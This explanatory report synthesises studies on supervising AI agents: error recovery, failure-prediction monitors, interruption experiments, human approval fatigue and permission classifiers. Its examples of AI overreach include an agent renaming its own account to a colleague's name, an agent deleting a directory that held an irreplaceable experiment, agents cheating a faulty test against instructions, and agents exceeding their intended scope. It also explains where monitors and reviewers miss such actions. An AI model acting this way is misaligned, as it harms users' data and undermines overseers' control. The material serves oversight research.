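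That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers chose failed runs and recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the failure. An error that an agent had fully removed would not have qualified. The coding study offers a fairer comparison because it includes successful runs. Error signals appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). Agents responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs, but only 37% of the failed ones. Easier tasks may explain part of that difference, since their error messages are probably easier to act on.

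The Villanova researchers also judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have started again with the same fault. The researchers based these judgements on reading the traces and did not rerun the agents. If these judgements are roughly right, any schedule of checks that relies on going back and trying again would often fail to correct the error.

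Claude, a language model, did all the Villanova annotation, and the researchers report checking only a few of its labels by hand. For 88 runs, they could compare the step Claude chose with an earlier human label. The two matched exactly in 40 runs. Claude chose an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11, and the researchers reviewed those 11 themselves. The labels differ partly because people had marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while Claude looked for the first wrong state that led to it. The collection that the human labels come from also has errors, including 25 failures attributed to an agent when the surrounding software, after a crash, gave a final answer that no agent had produced.

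### The renamed account

The Villanova paper takes its main example from a test outside its 95 runs, in which agents work at a simulated software company. An agent built on Amazon's Nova Pro model had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was using the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page with its second browser action, and seven actions later it had changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", so the staff directory listed two people with that name.

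The agent guessed at two web addresses and ran two searches, but none of these worked. It then opened a conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". After that, it reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex Turner to reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied nothing and had not restored the account's name.

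The screen showed evidence against the agent's beliefs. The directory listed the duplicate name, and the conversation with Mike Chen had his name at the top. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent, and both came before the long wait. An administrator can reverse the renaming, but the message can't be taken back once a colleague has read it.

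An alarm for repeated turns would have saved most of the 22 minutes, but it would have gone off only after both actions had taken effect. Requiring approval for user account changes would have caught the renaming, and checking the recipient against the name in the greeting would have caught the message. Restoring the agent's own state would have left the account with the wrong name.

### Why some errors vanish and others last

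The studies' results differ partly because they sample different errors. *When to Intervene?* counts errors in both successful and failed runs. The Villanova study starts from failed runs and traces each back to an error that, by definition, no agent corrected. Agents of the same kind correct many errors quickly but miss the ones that make their other runs fail. In 71% of the coding study's 610 successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error, and a successful recovery took a median of five steps.

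Agents recover from some kinds of error much more often than others. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 619 failed runs by six models on long desktop tasks. About four-fifths of the failures began with a mistake in reading the screen, planning or deciding when to stop. These mistakes took a median of 17 steps to surface, and 60% surfaced only at the final step. When the researchers returned each agent to its own failed run immediately after the error and let it continue without help, the agents rescued only 48 of the 619 runs. In 33 of those 48, the error was a slip of execution, such as a misplaced click or a typing mistake, although such slips had caused only 118 of the failures. The agents rescued none of the roughly 130 runs that had failed because of a planning error. A misplaced click is visible on the screen at once, but an agent following a flawed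 plan can go through many screens that look plausible.

Hu and colleagues also restarted runs later, after the agent had built on its error. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in 15 of 51 runs when it resumed immediately, in 2 of 11 after twenty more steps and in none of 7 after twenty-five. No model recovered in any run after twenty-five steps. The researchers think this is largely because the agents could see only their latest twenty screenshots, which no longer showed the original mistake. The strongest models had too few runs to settle this. If Opus 4.8's true recovery rate were 2 in 11, it would still fail in all seven runs about a quarter of the time.

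In the same tests, GPT 5.5, a newer model, completed 85% of the tasks from a normal start, far more than the older models did, so there were fewer failures to study. But when it resumed its own failed runs, it mentioned the error in only 38% of cases. Operators have fewer errors to find when agents are better, but the remaining errors may not be much easier to notice.

Recovery also depends on the feedback an agent gets from its environment. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 human-labelled runs, in which agents solved the task after a first mistake only 30.5% of the time. Solving the task is a stricter measure than correcting a single error. In software repair, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases yet solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test would expose the fault and a passing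 one would confirm the repair. Agents working at a computer terminal usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time, because they had less feedback on whether a fix had worked. The club's agent would have no failing test to alert it to a wrong date on an invitation.

Without such feedback, a failed run can appear to be going well until it ends. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs ended with a step that looked correct by itself. Errors also came in clusters. In software repair, 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of steps that followed a correct one. This is consistent with errors causing further errors, though a difficult stretch of a task would produce the same pattern.

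About 43% of the failed runs in this collection went wrong gradually, with no single turning point. The coding study, by contrast, assigned a decisive error to every failure, though in some runs that error may be a product of the labelling scheme.

### When to wait and when to check

When an agent makes an error on a desktop task, there is a 55% chance that it will correct the error itself. Half of these corrections come within about two steps, so if the error is still there after two steps, the chance falls to about 38%. On web tasks, the chance falls from 33% to about 20% for errors that remain after three steps. An operator can therefore reasonably wait a few steps before intervening, but usually not much longer. In the coding study, failed attempts at recovery lasted a median of 12 steps, compared with five for successful ones.

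Waiting to intervene is safe only while the agent can't do anything irreversible. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the deletion destroyed weeks of computation, yet the run still counted as solved.

Software might help supervisors decide whether to step in. *When to Intervene?* describes a program that reads up to five recent steps and predicts whether the agent will correct an error by itself. Depending on the model, it identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that lasted. But the researchers told the program where each error had occurred, which an operator would not normally know. They also never interrupted the agents, and only experiments that do so can show whether the agents would have done better with help.

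Supervisors can't decide whether to wait for an agent to correct a hidden error, because they don't know that anything is wrong. For planning errors like those in the restarted runs, where no agent recovered, the best interval between checks is still 14 steps. The earlier estimate of about 22 steps allowed for self-recovery, but it used an average over all later errors, including slips that show on the screen.

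The timings from the coding study favour checking early. An operator who waits for a visible sign will typically arrive around step 16, when half of the failing runs have been locked in for several steps. But it is hard to predict from a run's early behaviour whether it will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that try to predict failure while a run is in progress. It measured accuracy as the chance that a program rates a failing run as riskier than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When both runs were attempts at the same task by the same agent, the programs scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in the run. Stopping runs early became worthwhile only at scores of roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

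Published scores for such monitors are often much higher because they combine results from easy and hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. A predictor based only on these success rates scores 0.90 over all twenty runs, even though it makes the same prediction for every attempt at a task. It can therefore help an operator choose which tasks to supervise closely, but not decide whether to stop a run in progress.

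A monitor does better when it is given the task's requirements. Zhao and colleagues had a language model read the opening part of each run and judge whether the run had already locked in. Given only the task's name, it caught 18.2% of the locked-in runs. Given the requirements as well, it caught 28.8%. For errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the share caught rose from 3% to 22%. But the model rarely gave a warning before lock-in.

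An early check should therefore compare the agent's assumptions with something outside the run, because looking for signs of trouble will find little. In the club's case, the secretary could ask the agent after about five steps for the invitation's date, place and recipients, then compare them with the minutes and also with the hall booking, since the minutes are ambiguous. That would take perhaps half a minute. It would not catch a later error, such as the agent picking the wrong mailing list at step 30, so the secretary would need to check again before the agent sends anything.

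## Experiments that interrupt agents in the middle of a task

To find out whether agents do better with outside help, researchers have to interrupt some runs, leave matching runs alone and compare the outcomes. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, did this with a program that predicted failure very well. On two of their three benchmarks, interrupting agents when the program predicted failure never helped and sometimes did great damage. (The paper is also listed under the shorter title *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*.)

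### A critic that predicts failure

The program, which the researchers call a critic, is a small language model that estimates at each step how likely the run is to fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labelled with how its run ended. On tasks outside its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it rated a step from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run 94% of the time. That score combines steps from 21 tasks, so part of it may come from telling hard tasks from easy ones.

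The critic interrupted the agent when the estimated probability of failure passed 60%, up to three times per run. One kind of interruption, a rollback, undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. The other left the action in place but added a warning that the critic predicted failure, ending "Please reconsider your approach." Neither included an explanation of what was wrong. The researchers tested four versions, using each kind of interruption with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities corrected for overconfidence.

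The experiments tested three agents on 100 HotPotQA questions, which require facts from several articles; 30 GAIA tasks, which involve web searches and other tools; and 202 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success when left alone | Change in points, worst to best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −7.3 to −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | −3.7 to 0.0 |
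| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −29.3 to −26.0 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −10.0 to −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −11.1 to −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −34.4 to −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +1.1 to +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | −1.3 to +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | −0.8 to +0.5 |

MiniMax's losses on the first two benchmarks are far too large to be due to chance. The gain of 2.8 points is much less certain (p = 0.014). It was the best result from four versions, and the household experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more. The smaller losses on GAIA are also uncertain, because the experiment used only 30 GAIA tasks.

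### Recovered runs and disrupted runs

An interruption can rescue a run that would have failed, or spoil one that would have succeeded. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails when left alone. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that interruption turns into successes. The disruption rate d is the share of the agent's successes that interruption turns into failures. Recoveries add pr to the success rate and disruptions subtract (1 − p)d, so

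change in success = pr − (1 − p)d

This is positive only if pr is greater than (1 − p)d, which rearranges to

p > d/(r + d)

In one set of 100 HotPotQA runs, the Qwen agent failed 42 questions when left alone. Interruption recovered 7 of those failures but disrupted 11 of the 58 successes, a net loss of four correct answers. At these rates of recovery (17%) and disruption (19%), interruption helps overall only if the agent would otherwise fail more than 53% of the time.

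Vasudev and colleagues propose measuring these rates in a pilot of about 50 tasks before deciding whether to use a critic. In their household pilot, Qwen failed 89% of the time, with r about 0.12 and d about 0.56. The threshold was 0.56/0.68, or 82%, so the formula predicted a gain:

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045

That is about 4.5 points, close to the 4.7 that rollback achieved in the pilot.

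Interruption helped in this pilot even though the disruption rate was nearly five times the recovery rate, because there were far more failures to recover than successes to disrupt. If the pilot ran each task three times, as most of the experiments did, the rates correspond to 16 recoveries among 134 failures and 9 disruptions among 16 successes. The paper sometimes confuses the rates with the counts. It attributes the household gains to a ratio d/r below 1, but only the ratio of disrupted to recovered runs was below 1. Its combined counts for HotPotQA and GAIA are also hard to accept. With the 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions listed for MiniMax, the success rate would have barely changed, but it fell by at least 26 points.

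The pilot correctly predicted that interruption would help, but it overestimated the gain. Qwen failed 94% of the time in the full household experiment. At that failure rate, the formula with the pilot's r and d would predict a gain of about 8 points, but rollback gained only 1 to 2. A disruption rate estimated from perhaps 16 successful runs is bound to be rough. With a reliable agent, r is the harder rate to estimate, because an agent that fails one task in ten will fail only about five times in a 50-task pilot.

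Better prediction would bring only a limited gain. If the critic interrupted only runs that were going to fail, d would be zero and the gain would be pr. On HotPotQA, this best-case gain was 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the agent. (The paper variously gives the limit as 4 to 8 points, 3 to 8 points, and 1 to 3 points in favourable conditions.) Running the agent twice and always choosing the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points. But that requires a perfect judge and two runs that leave the world unchanged, which rules out tasks like sending the dinner club's invitation.

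The limit is low because, even with perfect prediction, telling these agents to try again rescued only 11% to 18% of their failures. An intervention that supplied the missing fact might rescue many more.

### Early and late interruptions

In every disrupted run in the analysis, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps if left alone. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, the Qwen agent immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo", but after three interruptions it answered in Chinese characters instead of the required English term. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, because each interruption tended to set off new searches and further interruptions until the agent had used up its 15 actions.

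An AUROC of 0.94 does not rule out such false alarms, because a critic can rank steps well and still score most of them above the 60% threshold. In the 100 Qwen runs described earlier, the critic interrupted 78 runs three times each. Only 42 of the 100 would have failed without interruption, so the critic interrupted at least 36 runs three times that would have succeeded on their own. Even with the best threshold, Qwen scored three points lower than it did unassisted. Interrupting equally often but at random gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold.

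The researchers also tried allowing interruptions only after step 5. On HotPotQA, this raised Qwen's success rate from 51% to 53%, still below the 57% it achieved alone. On the household tasks, the delay eliminated the gain from interrupting. Qwen succeeded 4.3% of the time with late rollbacks and 5.8% with late warnings, the latter no better than when it worked alone. These differences are small, but they suggest that waiting prevents harmful interruptions when an agent is usually right and helpful ones when it is usually wrong.

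This is compatible with the evidence from recorded runs, which favoured checking early, because an operator can check a run without interrupting it. A vague warning at step 1 can disrupt the agent, but reading the trace at step 5 cannot, because it adds nothing to the agent's history. Checking early is still useful as long as the operator intervenes only after finding a definite mistake.

### Systems with more specific alarms

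*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from interruptions that identify a problem. At each step, the system examines the agent's current action and its five most recent rounds of reasoning, action and observation. If the action is invalid, the system prompts the agent for a valid one. If the agent is repeating itself, stalling or relying on unsupported claims, the system gives it a description of the failure and up to five lessons from earlier recoveries. It then monitors the next ten rounds and saves a new lesson only if the agent recovers.

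With Qwen3.5-9B as both agent and supervisor, Sentry raised the average reward on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, from 0.170 to 0.468. On AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps, the share of checks passed rose from 25.6% to 38.5%. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, the share of issues solved rose from 20% to 30%. The agent also got further through recorded web tasks.

The clearest evidence comes from 200 points at which Sentry diagnosed a behavioural failure. Ji and colleagues continued each run twice from the same state, once with Sentry's guidance and once without. The guided run scored higher in 74 pairs, the same in 101 and lower in 25. Some of those differences are due to chance, because an agent can act differently each time it continues, but chance alone would not favour the guided runs by about three to one. Sentry also has to choose when to intervene. When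 the researchers intervened without checking whether the agent needed help, WebShop reward fell to 0.136, below the unassisted agent's.

Sentry's messages were more specific than the critic's, which probably explains much of why Sentry helped and the critic did not, although the models and tasks also differed. A high failure rate alone cannot explain the difference, because both agents failed about equally often when left alone. Sentry's agent failed about 80% of the software repairs, and Qwen-3-8B failed at a similar rate on GAIA, where the critic's interruptions lowered its score.

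Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a model to catch an agent's error as it happens, before any symptoms appear. The model reads a run after every step and should raise an alarm at the earliest decisive error, the first step whose correction could still have led to success. It identified the exact step in 59.5% of failing runs. When it raised an alarm in a failing run, it was off by an average of 0.59 steps. It raised false alarms in 2.4% of successful runs, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general-purpose model.

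That false-alarm rate is probably lower than it would be in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues kept only successful runs without an invalid tool call or a visible departure from the goal. Most ordinary successful runs include an error from which the agent recovers, and an alarm at such an error might interrupt an agent that was about to fix it.

Zhang and colleagues measured prediction but did not test whether an alarm saved the task. Ji and colleagues later compared several systems, including AgentForesight, with Sentry. AgentForesight raised the share of successful software repairs from 20% to 24% but left the agent close to its unassisted score on the other three benchmarks. A rival team ran this test on a different agent, so the results may understate what AgentForesight can do, but they are another case in which good prediction produced little improvement.

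A third system lets the operator choose between early alarms and accurate ones. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, trained a monitor on runs labelled only as successes or failures. The monitor estimates the risk of failure after each turn, and a separate program decides whether to raise an alarm or wait. At its most accurate settings, the system correctly predicted the outcome of 78.8% of AppWorld runs and 94.3% of ALFWorld runs. These figures count both false alarms and missed failures as errors, and they measure only prediction.

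Baidya and colleagues also had three language models rate how relevant each turn of a failed run was to the failure. Across three sets of conversations and two of agent runs, the first turn rated highly relevant came on average 59% to 84% of the way through. An operator who wants earlier alarms therefore has to accept guesses based on little evidence. Checking every turn of a forty-step agent run would cost about $1.20 with GPT-5.2, compared with about a tenth of a cent or less with the trained monitor.

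| System | What triggers an alarm | How early it comes | False alarms | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudev and colleagues' critic | Estimated risk of failure above 60% | Often within the first two steps | At least 36 of 58 good runs in one set | Fell on most question and assistant tasks; rose slightly on some household tasks |
| Sentry | An invalid action, a loop, a stall or unsupported reasoning | Once the problem shows in recent steps | Human reviewers found 97 of 113 interventions helpful | Rose on all four benchmarks |
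| AgentForesight | The first error it judges decisive | Within 0.59 steps on average, when it catches a failing run | 2.4% of carefully filtered successful runs | Little change on three of four benchmarks in Ji and colleagues' test |
| Baidya and colleagues' monitor | Estimated risk, weighed against the value of waiting | The operator chooses | Included in the accuracy figures | Prediction only |

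### Correcting an error after other agents have seen it

In all these experiments, each error stayed within a single run. When agents share their work, an error can also spread to other agents before anyone corrects it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

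Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Vaid then added one line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so most agents still copied the cheat after it was marked as rejected.

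Another experiment provides weaker evidence that rejected cheats spread. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated. However, in an earlier experiment, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work, after being told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Seeing the rejected cheats may therefore have done little to increase cheating.

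An explanation reduced cheating more than a label did. With one cheater in a team and no verdict in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second warning. Warnings were less effective if they came after the record had marked the cheat as accepted, with 82% of agents still cheating. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried an "accepted" label, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings from honest agents, compared with 30% without warnings.

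Replacing the agent also helped. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. Among fresh agents that took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated. Similarly, Zhao found that an agent makes fewer arithmetic errors after a fresh start from a correct value.

These results probably overstate how persistent ordinary mistakes are. Cheating lets an agent pass a faulty test that no honest solution can pass, but an agent gains nothing by keeping a wrong dinner date. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Still, if the club had a second agent printing place cards from the calendar, the secretary should replace the wrong date and explain the change, because a note marking the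 old entry as disputed would leave "6 May" there for the second agent to copy.

### When the intervener is a person

None of these experiments had a person decide when to intervene. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to human correction by changing the information available to models while they were reasoning, but it used mathematics and programming benchmarks. The formula applies to any intervener, but a person's recovery and disruption rates could be very different from a critic's.

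People can give an agent information it lacks. For example, a secretary who has seen the hall booking can tell the agent that the dinner is on 5 June. Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, so it contained no outside facts. With the explanation, success rose from 49.7% to 54.0% for Qwen but fell from 36.7% to 24.7% for MiniMax.

Even a correct criticism helps only if the agent uses it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compared two ways of organising models on 4,181 mathematics problems. On the harder problems, models that discussed their answers as equals were more accurate than a team with a dedicated reviewer. The paper concludes that others may not act on a reviewer's criticism even when the reviewer is precise. An operator who corrects an agent should therefore check that the correction appears in the draft and the calendar.

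Some successful interventions carry no risk of disruption because they begin after a run has failed. Ma et al. (2026), in *DoVer*, turned 18% to 28% of failed runs into successes by testing possible explanations for each failure. An operator cannot use these recovery rates to justify interrupting a run that may be going well.

The more reliable an agent is, the more careful its operator has to be about interrupting it. If an agent fails one task in ten and the operator can rescue half of those failures by interrupting, the success rate rises by 5 percentage points. That gain disappears if the interruptions also cause 5.6% of the otherwise successful runs to fail.

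A low false-alarm rate makes this much easier. If AgentForesight's figures held for such an agent and every false alarm spoiled a good run, the 2.4% false-alarm rate would lower the success rate by about 2.2 percentage points. Alarms at the exact step of the error would cover about 6 of every 100 tasks, so fixing slightly more than a third of those tasks would more than offset that loss.

The formula also gives every failure the same weight, which is wrong for irreversible actions. If avoiding one failure is worth as much as k successful runs, the threshold becomes d/(kr + d). With the household pilot's rates and k = 10, it falls from 82% to 32%. For the club, a wrong invitation to 300 people could easily be ten times as bad as one that goes out a day late. Requiring approval before the mailing also causes very little disruption, because a correct draft needs only a yes and the agent has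 almost finished its work.

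## Experiments on how well people review agents' actions

Requiring approval before the mailing protects the club only if the secretary notices a mistake in the draft. People can be very bad at this, as Anthropic found in an experiment published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming study with its coding agent, Claude Code, which asked their permission as it worked. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

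The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, the program that can answer such prompts in a person's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Requiring consent from both would have raised that share only to 89.6%, because the testers blocked just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

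### What could explain the testers' results

The testers were not working on their own code, which could account for a good part of the low rate. People have more reason to read a command when their own files are at risk, and a tester may fairly assume that a test environment holds nothing worth protecting. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not that the study measured their approvals. If this made them more careful, as it usually does, ordinary users would do even worse. But they may also have concluded that nothing real was at stake.

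Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published the figures in the post announcing the classifier as the default. This casts more doubt on the classifier's 89% than on the 13.6%. The test would have been easy for the classifier if the dangerous commands resembled those it was built to stop. The post also omits how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

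The code belonged to someone else throughout each session, and the evaluation and the company's interest did not change either, so none of these conditions can by itself explain a fall from 17% to 5%. At most, having nothing at stake may have made the testers bored sooner.

Differences between testers, rather than the effect of fifty prompts, may explain part of the decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each tester saw it. Testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely both to reach the fiftieth prompt and to miss the dangerous command.

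### Approval fatigue and older research on attention

The most likely cause is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after answering many requests that they should nearly always approve. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

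The prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in that script to run.

Psychologists studied lapses of attention long before AI agents existed. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps for two hours and respond whenever it made a double step. They caught about 85% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 75% after that.

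Anthropic's testers lost about 70% of their initial rate, compared with about 12% for Mackworth's watchers. Mackworth's watchers knew exactly what to look for, and it appeared several times in each half-hour, whereas the testers were shown only one dangerous command and had no warning that there would be any. Expectation probably matters more here than tiredness, because after fifty harmless prompts people naturally expect the next one to be harmless too.

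Research on automation suggests that relying on it can also make people worse at supervising it. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation": a machine that takes over routine work leaves a person to handle its failures, but also takes away the practice needed to handle them. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris wrote about people "out of the loop", who lose track of a task's state because automation is doing it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this work to agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". For example, a secretary who only approves the mailing of an invitation may never have opened the minutes they would have read if they had written it themselves.

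### How the classifier decides

Automated review avoids the problem of boredom but has other weaknesses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks an agent's actions. Many actions skip this check. The agent can freely read and search files and edit those inside the project folder, because reading changes nothing and the project's version history makes edits easy to review. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule.

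The classifier receives the user's messages and the action the agent is attempting. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might bias it towards approval, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain hostile instructions. A quick first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, a slower stage reasons about the same material before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick stage flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two stages together blocked 0.4% of them.

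After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over the decisions again. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the run ends. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the classifier is now on by default in interactive terminal sessions under every subscription plan.

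An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 risky actions that agents had attempted in real work. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, if a user asked an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite its shared history.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested this weakness independently in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). They gave three coding agents tasks such as deleting old files, but the requests left out an intended limit, for example that only the user's own files should be deleted. Claude Code's classifier allowed 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the intended limits and blocked 19 of the 52 that stayed within them. Codex's classifier allowed 93% of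 the excessive actions, and Qwen Code's allowed 80%.

These results are much worse than 89% because the actions looked routine. In 132 of the 143 excessive actions across the three products, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything its tools had returned, so a checker had no way to apply it. When Yang and colleagues added a statement of the limits to each request and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 16 of 24 to 2, and its false blocks fell from 42% to 2%. (The 16 differs from the original 13 because the classifier does not always make the same decision.) When the agents repeated 128 tasks each with the limits stated, none of them attempted an excessive action.

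The person who makes a request often knows the rule the agent is missing. This is probably the best argument for keeping a person involved, but it also suggests that the person's knowledge is more useful in the instructions than in answers to fifty prompts.

### Fewer prompts do not guarantee better answers

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence against the idea that people would review prompts more carefully if a classifier handled the routine ones and left them fewer to read. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. The day's tasks required eleven of these, and the other seven went further than the user had asked, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

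People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. For another group, a model approved eight routine actions and left the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, for people to review. This group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions. Screening cut the average time spent from 142 seconds to 120, but it did not make people better at telling excessive actions from acceptable ones.

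A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only 40% of excessive actions. An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the agent is waiting and its request looks reasonable, while a "never" rule doesn't depend on anyone's attention later.

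Some approvals in this experiment were not lapses. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call that nobody had requested but few people would mind. The assistant was simulated, so nobody lost money on a lounge pass.

### When to ask for confirmation

An operator can also ask for fewer, better-timed checks. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. The participants usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, reviewed the steps from the beginning until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point.

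Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to ask. Suppose the person has confirmed that everything up to step i is right, and the next check comes at step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = c + P × V(j) + Σ Pₘ × (Dₘ + Kₘ + Rₘ + V(m − 1))

Here c is the time a check takes, P is the chance that all the steps since i are right, and V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from step j. The sum covers every step m where the first error could be. Pₘ is the chance that the first error is at m, Dₘ is the time to find it, Kₘ is the time to explain the correction, and Rₘ is the time the agent needs to redo the work from m to j. The task then continues from step m − 1, the last correct one. The program starts with the final step, where it always asks for a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from each earlier step.

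Young's formula for the interval between checks makes a similar trade-off, but this model also includes the time a person needs to find the error and lets error rates vary from step to step. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had checks at nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, but only at the end when it got 99% right. In other simulations, checking at random steps took only slightly longer than following the model's schedule, provided the number of checks was right, so an operator can choose their positions roughly.

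In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played a cooking game. They did each kind of task twice, once with checks along the way and once with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% longer when it came late.

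The 13.5% figure applies to runs that contain an error, because all the compared runs did. When the error came late, the intermediate checks added about 12 seconds, and they would probably add about as much to a run without errors. The checks in this study saved 36 seconds on average in runs with an error, so they would save time overall only if the agent made an error in more than about a quarter of its runs. At the accuracy the study assumed, agents would make an error in about two-thirds of their runs.

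The model includes time but not harm, so, like Young's formula, it needs an extra check before any irreversible action. Zhou and colleagues suggest such mandatory checks for high-stakes actions as future work. They also noticed that participants wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed trivial, such as filling a shopping cart, even though agents often failed at that task. People's sense of the stakes is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will fail.

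### Errors that look fine

A well-timed check still fails if the person misses the error. In Zhou and colleagues' eight-person study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, although the model assumes that people always recognise a wrong result.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied less obvious errors. In the experiment, 36 people did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not reveal. The instructions warned that passing these tests did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

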